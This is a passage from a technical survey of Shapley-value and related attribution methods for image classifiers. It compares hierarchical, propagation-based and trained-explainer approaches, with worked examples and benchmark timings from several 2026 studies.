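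The method is exact if the classifier returns 1 when at least one relevant pixel is visible and 0 otherwise, which is a strong assumption. The k relevant pixels are then interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each a Shapley value of 1/k. A quadrant without relevant pixels never changes the output, so its value is zero and discarding it loses nothing. A quadrant with a relevant pixel always has a positive value, because showing it alone raises the output from 0 to 1. With τ = 0 and s = 1, h-Shap therefore finds every relevant pixel and gives it the correct score.

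Some tasks roughly fit this assumption if it is applied to parts large enough to recognise instead of single pixels. For example, a blood smear is infected if it contains at least one infected cell. Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on malaria smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, street photographs with green traffic lights, and artificial images containing crosses. h-Shap ran 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods, and its maps matched the labelled objects better. However, when they reduced the minimum part size to 5 by 5 pixels on the smears, the map broke down because the network cannot recognise a cell from such a small piece.

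An object that crosses a boundary can cause a worse failure. Suppose an object sits in the centre of the image and the classifier recognises it only when all four quarters are visible. In the first round, h-Shap gives each quadrant a value of 1/4 and keeps all four. In the second round, it shows parts of only one quadrant at a time, so the output is always 0 and the search discards everything. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results, which would help if some grid position keeps the object whole.

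An ordinary class score does not fit the assumption either, because a sheep's head and body contribute different amounts to it. The final map's equal scores could not show that the head matters more.

### A tree that follows the image

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, keep the unequal scores and replace the square grid with a binary partition tree. To build the tree, the algorithm treats every pixel as a region, then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

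$$\text{dist}=c^2\cdot a\cdot\sqrt{p}$$

Here a and p are the area and perimeter of the merged region, and c² is the sum of its squared colour ranges over the three channels. Regions of similar colour therefore merge early, while the area term keeps the tree from becoming lopsided. Reducing an image of n pixels to a single region takes n − 1 merges. The merging does not use the classifier.

The attribution then works down the tree. If the top split separates the sheep from the grass, two evaluations give scores of 9 for the sheep alone and 1 for the grass. Each region's value is the average of its contributions with the other region hidden and with it visible, which is (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5 for the sheep and 0.5 for the grass. The sheep has the larger value, so the method splits it into head and body. Evaluating each part with the grass hidden and with it visible takes four more evaluations and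 gives values of 5 for the head and 3.5 for the body.

These are Owen values, which average a feature's marginal contribution only over orders that keep each group together. This excludes the order head–grass–body, where the grass comes between two parts of the sheep. In this example the Owen and Shapley values agree, as they do whenever interactions involve at most two features. They differ for the score of 12 that requires the head, body and legs together. If the tree separates the head from the other two, the head gets 6 and the body and legs get 3 each, whereas each part's Shapley value is 4. The choice of tree therefore affects the attributions even when the method explores the whole tree.

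Each further level splits twice as many regions, each in twice as many contexts. One level takes 2 evaluations, two levels take 10 and three take 42. For a balanced tree with R regions at the bottom, the total is ⅔(R² − 1), plus two evaluations for the empty and full images. Without those two, 32 regions take 682 evaluations and 256 take 43,690. Splitting a standard image down to single pixels would take about 1.7 billion, or 19 days at 1 ms each. The total is far smaller than the number of coalitions, but it still grows quadratically with the number of features.

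ShapBPT therefore runs with a fixed budget and always splits the region with the largest score next. When the budget runs out, it divides the score of each unsplit region equally among that region's pixels. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead orders regions by their weight in the average, which halves at every level. Taken literally, that would explore the tree level by level, regardless of the scores.) Choosing regions by score, as h-Shap also does, can miss parts whose contributions cancel out. If two parts of a region contribute 5 and −5, the region scores zero, and the search may never split it.

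Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with axis-aligned splits, which halve each rectangle along its longer side, as the SHAP software does. They tested both versions with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. Averaged over seven experiments with different models and datasets, the partition tree did better. On ResNet50, though, the axis-aligned version had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score.

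The partition tree had its clearest advantage on an artificial model whose output is the fraction of a labelled object's pixels that are visible. It performed best on 574 images at all three budgets, and the axis-aligned version needed a much larger budget to get similar results. But this model is additive, so every region's score is exact from the start, and the only error comes from regions that straddle the object's outline. A tree built from colour boundaries is well suited to reducing that error. The experiment shows how quickly the tree can trace an object, but it is little evidence of how the tree would perform on a classifier with interactions, or one that relies on the background.

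Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, retested both versions on five datasets, averaging over three networks. The partition tree had the better deletion score on four datasets, while the axis-aligned splits had the better insertion score on four. On ImageNet, for example, the partition tree scored 0.175 on deletion and 0.792 on insertion, compared with 0.280 and 0.847 for axis-aligned splits. Grouping pixels by colour evidently does not improve every measure of faithfulness.

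### Shapes as features

Prabhakaran and colleagues' own method, MorphoSHAP, takes its regions from a decomposition called the Tree of Shapes. For a greyscale image, the procedure is:

1. Choose a brightness level and separate the pixels below it from those at or above it.
2. Find the connected areas in each set and fill their holes. A bright clock face with dark numerals becomes one solid disc.
3. Repeat for other levels. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested.
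4. Sort the shapes by area, and discard any that overlaps those already kept by more than 50%.

MorphoSHAP treats each remaining shape as a player and uses KernelSHAP to estimate its Shapley value from 1,024 coalitions. It fills hidden shapes with mid-grey. Pixels outside all the shapes stay visible in every coalition, so they cannot receive credit. MorphoSHAP also labels each shape by size and geometry, such as "small circle", so users can compare explanations across images.

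Nested shapes complicate the map because a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is visible. Suppose the sheep's eye alone raises the score by 4, and the overlap rule keeps both the eye and the head that contains it. Showing either shape reveals the eye, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. The map adds up the Shapley values of all the shapes that contain a pixel, so the eye's pixels get 4 and the rest of the head gets 2, even though the classifier ignores the rest of the head.

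To choose a sampling budget, the researchers varied the number of coalitions from 32 to 4,096 on 200 images and three networks:

| Coalitions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.871 | 0.264 |
| 64 | 0.873 | 0.248 |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.245 |
| 256 | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| 1,024 | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| 4,096 | 0.875 | 0.244 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues say that both scores level off after 1,024 coalitions, though in their table the scores are already constant to three decimals from 256. They treat this as support for a budget of 1,024, but a level score does not prove that the Shapley estimates have converged. KernelSHAP's error should shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the typical error with 4,096 coalitions should be about a quarter of that with 256, yet the scores did not reflect this difference. They depend only on the order of the shapes, and averaging over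 many images can hide changes in order that raise the score on some images and lower it on others.

The estimates may be exact for some images, since ten shapes form only 1,024 coalitions. A direct check would be to repeat the estimate with different random coalitions and compare the individual scores, as Mitchell and colleagues did for permutation sampling.

The choice of regions mattered far more than the budget. Using four size levels in the decomposition instead of eight lowered the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.737, while allowing shapes to overlap by up to 90% raised it to 0.902. Part of this may come from the test itself, which adds and removes whole shapes instead of pixels, so changing the regions changes the steps of the curve as well as the explanation.

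### Building a group of patches one at a time

An earlier alternative skips the Shapley average and searches directly for a small group of patches that is enough for the classifier. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, start with every patch hidden. At each step, they reveal the patch that gives the highest class score when combined with those already revealed. A second version starts from the full image and removes whichever patch lowers the score most.

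The first step takes d evaluations, the second d − 1, and so on, for a total of d(d + 1)/2. For 196 patches this is 19,306 evaluations, about as many as permutation sampling uses for 98 orders. For the individual pixels of a standard image, the total would be 1.3 billion. A user who wants only the first eight patches can stop after 1,540 evaluations.

Choosing patches jointly avoids redundant evidence. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a score equal to the sum of the distinct numbers visible in an image. If the numbers are 5, 5 and 2, their Shapley values are 2.5, 2.5 and 2. Picking the top two by Shapley value shows both fives, for a score of 5. The greedy method picks a five and then the 2, for a score of 7.

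The test used 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With only 4% of each image visible, the classifier was 90% accurate on patches chosen by the greedy method and 25% accurate on patches chosen by Shapley value. The Shapley values were estimated from only 200 random samples, so noise may have made their ranking worse. The test also measures almost exactly what the greedy method maximises at each step. In addition, the greedy method used separate rankings for insertion and deletion, while the Shapley method used one ranking for both.

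The two greedy rankings can differ considerably. For a photograph of a duck, the insertion version selected patches of both the duck and the sea, while the deletion version selected only patches of the duck. Both versions rank the patches but don't give them scores that add up to the output.

The greedy search can also miss patches that raise the score only when they are visible together. With two such patches, neither looks useful by itself, so the search may choose many weaker patches before it finds the pair.

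## Replacing per-image sampling with propagation or a trained explainer

Grouping pixels reduces the number of evaluations, but every new image still needs its own sample of coalitions. Propagation methods avoid this by passing approximate Shapley values through the network's layers. Trained explainers sample coalitions during training instead, after which a second network predicts the scores for each new image in one pass.

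### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed in 2016 and 2017, is a backward pass with one change. A ReLU's derivative describes only a tiny change to its input, so DeepLIFT replaces it with a ratio of differences. If a unit's weighted sum is t on the image and t′ on the baseline, and r is the ReLU, the multiplier is

$$m=\frac{r(t)-r(t')}{t-t'}$$

The backward pass combines these multipliers with the weights as it would combine derivatives, then multiplies each pixel's result by the pixel's change from the baseline. Completeness holds because every unit passes on exactly its own change in output. In the wool example, where saliency gave a score of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the wool gets the correct score of 1.

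This version is called the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues describe both it and integrated gradients as computing a form of average gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU's input changes at a constant rate as the input moves from the baseline to the image, so the two methods agree exactly. For the three-pixel network with a white baseline, one backward pass gives the attributions 0.34, −9.49 and −2.36, which integrated gradients only approached after 100 steps. The two methods can differ in deeper networks.

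A second version, RevealCancel, handles units whose inputs pull in opposite directions. It sorts the contributions to each unit into a positive and a negative group, averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can enter, and divides the result within each group in proportion to the contributions. With a black baseline, the three-pixel network gives:

| Pixel | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
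|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| x₂ | 1.8 | 1.68 | 1.7 |
| x₃ | −0.5 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside KernelSHAP, computes Shapley values for each simple component of the network and multiplies them together through the layers. It can also average over several baselines. Ancona and colleagues note that with a single fixed baseline of zero, DeepSHAP is equivalent to the Rescale rule.

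Propagation loses exactness when it multiplies the results of successive steps, because Shapley values do not obey the chain rule. Suppose a head supplies 3 units of evidence and a body 1, and the score is the amount by which the total exceeds 3. The sum is linear, so its Shapley values are exactly 3 and 1. The ReLU that follows has only one input, so that input gets credit for the whole change in output. Multiplying the two steps gives the head 0.75 and the body 0.25. The correct values are 0.5 each, because the score is 1 when both parts are visible and 0 otherwise. RevealCancel makes the same error here, since both contributions are positive.

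The scores can also depend on how someone wrote the network. These two functions return the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first but 2 and −1 for the second. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

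With one baseline, these methods need about as much arithmetic as computing a gradient, plus a forward pass on the baseline. DeepSHAP with 100 baselines needs about 100 times as much. Neither amount depends on the number of features.

### Passing random coalitions through the layers

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), the method of Ancona and colleagues, starts from a formula that is still exact. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, so

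$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_k[v(S\cup\{i\})]-\mathbb{E}_k[v(S)]\Bigr)$$

where 𝔼ₖ averages over all coalitions of k other features. Instead of sampling those coalitions, DASP calculates what they do to each layer on average. Let n = d − 1 be the number of other features, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of their contributions to a unit in the first layer. When k random features are visible and the rest are zero, the unit's weighted sum has mean kμ and variance kσ²(n − k)/(n − 1). DASP passes means and variances like these through every later layer to the class score.

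In the three-pixel network, x₂ and x₃ contribute 0.2 and −0.5 to unit A. If one of them is visible at random, the sum has a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.35. DASP treats the sum as normally distributed, which gives a mean ReLU output of 0.077. The true mean is 0.1, because the two possible outputs are 0.2 and 0. Revealing x₁ as well raises the mean output to 1.45 in both calculations, so DASP estimates x₁'s marginal contribution for this coalition size as 1.37 instead of 1.35. Averaged over all three sizes, x₁'s score for this unit is 1.424, while the exact value is 1.417.

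Later layers can introduce larger errors. A ReLU's output is no longer normally distributed, but DASP replaces it with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. DASP also treats the units in a layer as independent, although the same coalition determines all of them. For example, if two units always have the same output and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference is always zero. DASP nevertheless gives it a positive variance, which a ReLU would turn into a positive mean output.

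DASP has no sampling error, but its running time still grows with the number of features. Each combination of feature and coalition size takes two propagations, one with the feature and one without, and carrying variances roughly doubles the arithmetic. Using K sizes for d features therefore takes about as much computation as 4Kd evaluations. With ten sizes, this is 7,840 evaluations for 196 features and 2 million for the pixels of a standard image, or 33 minutes for the pixels at 1 ms per evaluation. Using every coalition size for the pixels would take 117 days.

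Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on a medical model with 18 features, a DNA classifier with 200 positions, and a digit classifier with 784 pixels. DASP approximated the Shapley values more closely than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or occlusion did, and sampling methods needed significantly more evaluations to match it. Computing the reference values for 50 digits took about four hours. None of the three models classified photographs. DASP would need additional rules to handle the attention layers in a vision transformer.

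### Training a network on the KernelSHAP regression

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer network without ever computing a Shapley value for it to copy. KernelSHAP finds the d scores for one image by fitting an additive model to the outputs on sampled coalitions. FastSHAP replaces those d unknown numbers with the outputs φᵢ(x, y; θ) of a network with weights θ, and averages the same squared error over images x and classes y:

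$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Coalitions again come from the Shapley kernel, and the scores must satisfy completeness. For any one image and class, only the Shapley values minimise the inner average. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum for every image therefore minimises the whole loss by returning exact Shapley values. Each training step has four parts:

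1. Draw an image, a class and a coalition.
2. Run the explainer on the full image to get d scores.
3. Add the same amount to every score so that they satisfy completeness.
4. Evaluate the value function on the coalition, and adjust θ to reduce the squared error.

Suppose the explainer returns 4, 3 and 1 for the head, body and grass of the sheep. These scores total 8 but should total 9, so the correction adds 1/3 to each, giving 4.33, 3.33 and 1.33. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the scores closer to the Shapley values overall. In this example, the sum of squared errors falls from 1.5 to 1.17, although the grass score moves further from its correct value of 0.5.

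If the coalition is the head alone, the output rises by 4, so the step lowers the head's score from 4.33, even though the correct value is 5. The steps move the score in the correct direction only when averaged over many coalitions. Jethani and colleagues reduce this noise by using 32 to 64 coalitions per input in their tabular experiments and pairing each coalition with its complement. The explainer can also pool information from similar inputs, which KernelSHAP cannot do because it solves each one separately. On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass through the explainer.

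FastSHAP works with any value function, but by default it uses a trained surrogate for the classifier, so its scores depend on two approximations, the surrogate's and the explainer's.

### ViT-Shapley

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* introduces ViT-Shapley, which applies the same loss to 196 image patches. The method hides patches by blocking the transformer's attention to them, and can fine-tune a copy of the classifier to handle missing patches. The explainer is another vision transformer, fine-tuned from an existing one, and returns scores for all classes at once. KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on these models, or about 100 seconds per image at 1 ms per sample.

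The paper also proves a bound on the explainer's average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)},\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$$

Here φ̂ denotes the predicted scores, φ the Shapley values, and 𝓛* the loss that the exact Shapley values would have. The bound shows that the predicted scores approach the Shapley values as the loss approaches 𝓛*, but it is hard to use as a guarantee. For 196 patches, H is about 5.85. If the scores sum to 1, guaranteeing a typical error of 10% of the average score requires a loss within about 0.000004 of 𝓛*. Interactions keep 𝓛* above zero, and calculating it requires the Shapley values that the method was designed to avoid computing. The bound also applies only to the average error over the training distribution, so the error on one image can be much larger.

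### Salvage fits probabilities instead

FastSHAP and ViT-Shapley still estimate Shapley values. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, keep the coalitions but change the fit, because squared error ignores the fact that a classifier's outputs are probabilities. Their explainer gives each patch one score for being visible, φ⁺, and another for being hidden, φ⁻. It adds up the relevant scores and applies a softmax:

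$$u(S)=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

Training reduces the difference between u(S) and the classifier's probabilities, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The attribution is φ⁺ − φ⁻.

This difference is not in general a Shapley value, although Naouar and colleagues call it one. Suppose a two-class model gives "sheep" log-odds of −2 when everything is hidden, and showing the head adds 3 while showing the body adds 1. Salvage can fit all four coalitions perfectly with scores of 3 and 1, which are the Shapley values of the log-odds. The Shapley values of the probability are 0.61 and 0.15, a ratio of about 4 to 1 rather than 3 to 1. If features interact in the log-odds, no perfect fit exists, and the scores also depend on the divergence and on which masks the training uses.

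Those masks no longer follow the Shapley kernel. Random masks often leave nearly all the images easy to classify, or nearly all of them hard. Salvage therefore selects patches with probability proportional to their current scores. For example, if three patches score 0, 1 and 3, their probabilities of being selected first are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Half the masks show the selected patches and half hide them. In an ablation test, this improved results clearly on two datasets and slightly on two others.

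### Learning a ranking from insertion and deletion

Two methods from 2026 train the explainer on the insertion and deletion tests instead of Shapley values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the fact that the area under an insertion curve is the average class probability over all numbers k of visible pixels, so evaluating one random k gives an unbiased estimate of the area.

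Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a small network to the classifier's intermediate layers that scores every pixel. During training, it adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top k pixels, and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the small network to raise the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the full image. Keeping or dropping a pixel is an abrupt choice with no useful derivative, so the backward pass substitutes a smooth curve.

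*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the sorting smooth. Its method, AHA, compares each region's score with a target value for every rank, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table until each sums to 1. Each entry gives a region's share of one rank, and adding the shares for the first k ranks produces a soft mask. A table for single pixels would have 2.5 billion entries, so training ranks the cells of a grid whose size varies from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28. The finished explainer still scores every pixel. Training also evaluates only 16 points on each curve.

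In these maps, only the order of the scores has a defined meaning, and even the order that gives the best insertion curve can differ from the Shapley order. In the earlier example with the numbers 5, 5 and 2, the Shapley values rank both fives above the 2, but the order with the best insertion curve puts the second five last because it adds nothing after the first.

A single ranking of pixels also cannot always be best for every k, because the best pair of pixels may not include the best single pixel. Møller and colleagues assume that this does not happen. They acknowledge that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, but point out that any single attribution map implies an order. Ra-NEM and AHA also need gradients from the classifier during training, whereas FastSHAP needs only its outputs.

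### When training pays for itself

Ra-NEM trains for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 images with six masks each, or 600,000 masked training passes. RISE uses 8,000 masks per image for ResNet50 in its original settings, so it would explain 75 images with the same number of masks. But each training pass also includes a backward pass, so it takes as much computation as two or three evaluations. Training Ra-NEM therefore takes about as much computation as explaining 150 to 225 images with RISE, or 300 to 450 with the 4,000 masks that RISE uses for VGG16. These estimates leave out the small network's own computation.

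The running times that Møller and colleagues report give a lower figure:

| Classifier | Training Ra-NEM | RISE, per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 700 s | 9.2 s | 76 images |
| ConvNeXt | 869 s | 14.2 s | 61 images |
| VGG16 | 980 s | 16.6 s | 59 images |
| Vision transformer | 913 s | 11.3 s | 81 images |

Either way, explaining a few hundred images or more takes less time than with RISE. Saving time compared with gradient methods takes many more images. Integrated gradients took 0.046 seconds per image on ResNet50, so Ra-NEM would have to explain about 16,000 images to make up for its training time. Training time falls to 252 seconds with one mask per image instead of six, but faithfulness (insertion area minus deletion area) also falls, from 0.607 to 0.520.

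AHA takes longer to train, at about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that its total time, including training, matches that of MDA, a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves separately for each image, after about 1,200 images. Matching TIS and ViT-CX, two faster methods that hide parts of a vision transformer's input, takes about 14,000 and 19,000 images respectively. These figures use elapsed training time on four processors, while the per-image times come from a single processor. Counting processor time instead would roughly quadruple the figures, to about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000 images.

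Salvage used 32 masks per image for 50 epochs on most of its datasets, or 1,600 masked evaluations per training image. KernelSHAP uses 100,000 evaluations for each image it explains, so training the explainer takes fewer evaluations in total once the number of images to explain exceeds about 1.6% of the number in the training set. This comparison leaves out the explainer's own passes and the fine-tuning of the classifier. Replacing or retraining the classifier means repeating all these calculations.

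### Errors without a warning

A sampling method tests the classifier on the image itself, whereas a trained explainer predicts the result from similar images. Suppose a classifier identifies nearly all the sheep in the training data by their heads but relies on a farm sign in one new photograph. Hiding the sign would reveal this, but a trained explainer could still mark the head. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong areas because it relies on prediction alone.

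The usual checks do not reveal errors in a trained explainer's map. Rerunning a sampling method with new masks exposes its random error, but a trained explainer returns the same map for an image every time. Checking completeness does not help with FastSHAP either, because its correction gives even a meaningless map the right total.

Naouar and colleagues warn that an explainer may become inconsistent with its classifier, especially on data unlike the training data. They propose using the explainer as the classifier, since Salvage can predict a class by adding up the scores for the full image. This guarantees that the prediction matches the explanation, but it replaces the model the user wanted to explain. The user could instead keep both models and treat disagreement as a warning. Exactly one of the two models was correct on 0.9% of photographs from ten ImageNet classes and on 9.5% of X-rays.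 Agreement would not prove that the map is right, because two models can reach the same class from different evidence.

AHA can optionally refine the explainer for each image by taking a few gradient steps using the classifier. To test this, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. Its accuracy on such images rose to 100%. An explainer trained on the original classifier first marked ordinary features of the class, then shifted to the circle over five refinement steps. A large change during refinement could therefore serve as a warning, although the test used only one artificial shortcut. Three refinement steps increase the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

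Good insertion and deletion scores are weaker evidence that an explainer reflects its classifier. Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer trained for one vision transformer to a second with smaller patches. The transferred explainer's insertion area minus deletion area was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the second transformer and 0.624 for MDA optimised on it. They present this as evidence that explainers transfer well. It also shows that an explainer can score highly on a classifier it wasn't trained on, probably because both classifiers respond to the same objects.

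Ra-NEM passes the weight randomisation test, with a correlation of only 0.05 between maps from the original and randomised classifiers. Møller and colleagues conclude that it has not simply learned to outline objects. But a network that only outlined objects would probably pass too if, like Ra-NEM, it used the outputs of the classifier's intermediate layers, because randomising the weights scrambles those outputs.

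For explainers that estimate Shapley values, a more direct check, based on the training loss, is to evaluate the classifier on a few hundred coalitions of the new image and compare the outputs with the corresponding sums of predicted scores. An unusually large error would justify running KernelSHAP on that image, though strong interactions can also cause a large error when the scores are correct.

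## What direct comparisons on images have measured

Four studies from 2026 ran gradient and sampling methods on the same photographs and networks. Their designs differ enough to change both the timings and the rankings.

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks: ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs, most of which restrict or approximate the transformer's attention. They report using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that adds an exact outline of each object. Before scoring a map, they took the absolute value of every attribution and rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1.

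Møller and colleagues tested nine methods, including their own Ra-NEM, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They measured faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and stability on 100. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with ten other methods on three networks and five datasets, and timed some of the methods on ImageNet. The fourth study, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), introduces a family of backward-pass methods. Its main comparison uses ViT-B/16 and 565 photographs from 50 classes. Each method's settings were chosen on 50 other photographs to best match the object's outline.

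The table covers the methods that matter most for comparing the two families. A dash means the study gives no figure alongside its results. Each study measures faithfulness differently, so faithfulness scores are comparable only within a study. Higher is better, except in the last three rows. Lower sensitivity means a more stable map.

| Study | Method | Features | Budget per image | Seconds per image | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
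|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues, 8 networks | Saliency | pixels | 1 gradient | 0.032 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| | SmoothGrad | pixels | — | 0.021 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| | Integrated gradients | pixels | — | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| | RISE | pixels, coarse masks | — | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| | LIME | superpixels | — | 1.49 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| | Occlusion | sliding window | — | 11.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
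| Møller and colleagues, 4 networks | Saliency | pixels | 1 gradient | 0.008 | 0.294 | 1.33 |
| | Integrated gradients | pixels | — | 0.092 | 0.374 | 1.30 |
| | RISE | pixels, coarse masks | — | 12.8 | 0.422 | 0.36 |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, 3 networks | Integrated gradients | pixels | — | 1.64 | 0.41 | — |
| | KernelSHAP | 50 superpixels | 1,024 evaluations | 0.82 | 0.51 | — |
| *Playing the Network Backward*, 1 network | Saliency | pixels | 1 gradient | 0.02 | 8.08 | 1.29 |
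| | SmoothGrad | pixels | 50 gradients | 1.12 | 7.02 | 0.60 |
| | KernelSHAP | 80 superpixels | 2,208 evaluations | 6.71 | 7.50 | 0.90 |

### Why the timings disagree

RISE took 1.4 times as long as integrated gradients in the first study and 140 times as long in the second, most likely because the studies used different numbers of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet50. If Møller and colleagues used the same number, the 9.2 seconds they measured on this network works out to 1.15 ms per mask. At that speed, the 0.67 seconds measured in the first study would be enough for only about 580 masks. Faster hardware in the first study is an unlikely explanation, since saliency took four times as long there as in the second.

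The SmoothGrad time from Nishankar and colleagues also looks odd. SmoothGrad needs a gradient for every noisy copy of the image, yet it took 21 ms, less than the 32 ms for saliency's single gradient. With 50 copies, it took 56 times as long as one gradient in *Playing the Network Backward*, and about 60 times as long in the timings by Muzellec and colleagues. SmoothGrad's maps were fairly stable in the Nishankar study, so it probably did average several copies. If so, the processor may have handled them in parallel, with most of the time going to fixed overhead. VarGrad uses the same noisy gradients but takes their variance instead of their average, and it took 40 ms. Differences of 10 or 20 ms in this study are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

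The 11 seconds that occlusion took may also reflect the software. If the square had 441 positions, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' setting, each evaluation took 25 ms, about as long as computing a whole gradient in the same study. This suggests that the software processed one position at a time. At 1 ms per evaluation, 441 positions would take less than half a second.

KernelSHAP was faster than integrated gradients on all three networks that Prabhakaran and colleagues timed. On ResNet-50, it took 0.42 seconds and integrated gradients took 0.81. KernelSHAP can be this fast because the pixels were grouped into 50 superpixels, so 1,024 evaluations give about 20 per feature. But integrated gradients took 18 times as long on ResNet-50 as in the study by Møller and colleagues, and about 25 times as long on a vision transformer. Without the number of steps, we can't tell how much of this difference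 comes from using more of them.

MorphoSHAP had the same limit of 1,024 coalitions as KernelSHAP but took only 0.13 seconds, enough time for about 160 evaluations at KernelSHAP's speed. Many images may have had only seven or eight shapes, which form 128 or 256 coalitions, so the method could stop before reaching the limit.

On a vision transformer, a KernelSHAP explanation took five times as long in *Playing the Network Backward* as in the study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, because it used 2.2 times as many evaluations and each took 3.0 ms instead of 1.3 ms. The slower explanation took about 335 times as long as one gradient and six times as long as SmoothGrad.

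### Which family looks more faithful

RISE had the higher average faithfulness (insertion area minus deletion area) in the study by Møller and colleagues. The average hides an even split between the networks:

| Network | RISE | Integrated gradients | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.396 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.158 |
| Vision transformer | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.325 |

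Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth masks suit older convolutional networks, which respond to connected regions, but not networks that cut the image into patches. ConvNeXt is convolutional but also starts by cutting the image into patches. They did not test this explanation, for example by changing the smoothness of the masks.

The order of RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt also depends on how the test hides pixels. The main results use a constant value for deletion and a blurred image as the starting point for insertion. When the researchers used one fill for both curves, RISE came out ahead with a constant, with blur and with noise. If those tests used the same images and maps as the main results, the scores for the opposite combination follow by arithmetic:

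| Deletion fill | Insertion starts from | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| blur | blur | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| constant | blur | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| blur | constant (calculated) | 0.212 | 0.019 |

The first two rows contain all four areas needed for the last row. Adding those rows and subtracting the third gives 0.191 + 0.160 − 0.332 = 0.019 for integrated gradients.

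The likely cause is that integrated gradients gives high scores to scattered pixels, and the usual combination of fills favours scattered maps. Deletion replaces the scattered pixels with a constant, which creates speckle that disrupts the classifier, so the curve falls quickly. Insertion adds sharp pixels to a blurred photograph, which restores fine detail, so the curve rises quickly. With the fills swapped, deletion only blurs a few isolated pixels, which changes little, and insertion puts a few isolated pixels on a blank background, where they show hardly anything.

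Another measure in the same study is the fraction of the image that must be replaced with a constant before the predicted class changes. Smaller fractions are better, and RISE had the smaller fraction on both networks tested, with 24% against 31% on ResNet50 and 44% against 53% on ConvNeXt. However, RISE did worse on ConvNeXt by the study's main measure.

The results of Prabhakaran and colleagues fit the explanation based on scattered pixels. On all three networks, integrated gradients had the better deletion score and KernelSHAP the better insertion score. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.142 and an insertion area of 0.397, compared with 0.227 and 0.749 for KernelSHAP. The comparison is uneven because the test added and removed whole superpixels for KernelSHAP but single pixels for integrated gradients. The published average insertion score for integrated gradients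 on ImageNet, 0.435, does not match the average of the scores for the three networks, 0.553. The main table uses the scores for the separate networks.

Changing the fill can affect scores as much as changing the method. When Prabhakaran and colleagues tried six fills with MorphoSHAP, its insertion area ranged from 0.786 to 0.882 and its deletion area from 0.186 to 0.337. Black scored worst on both tests, mainly because of its effect on satellite images.

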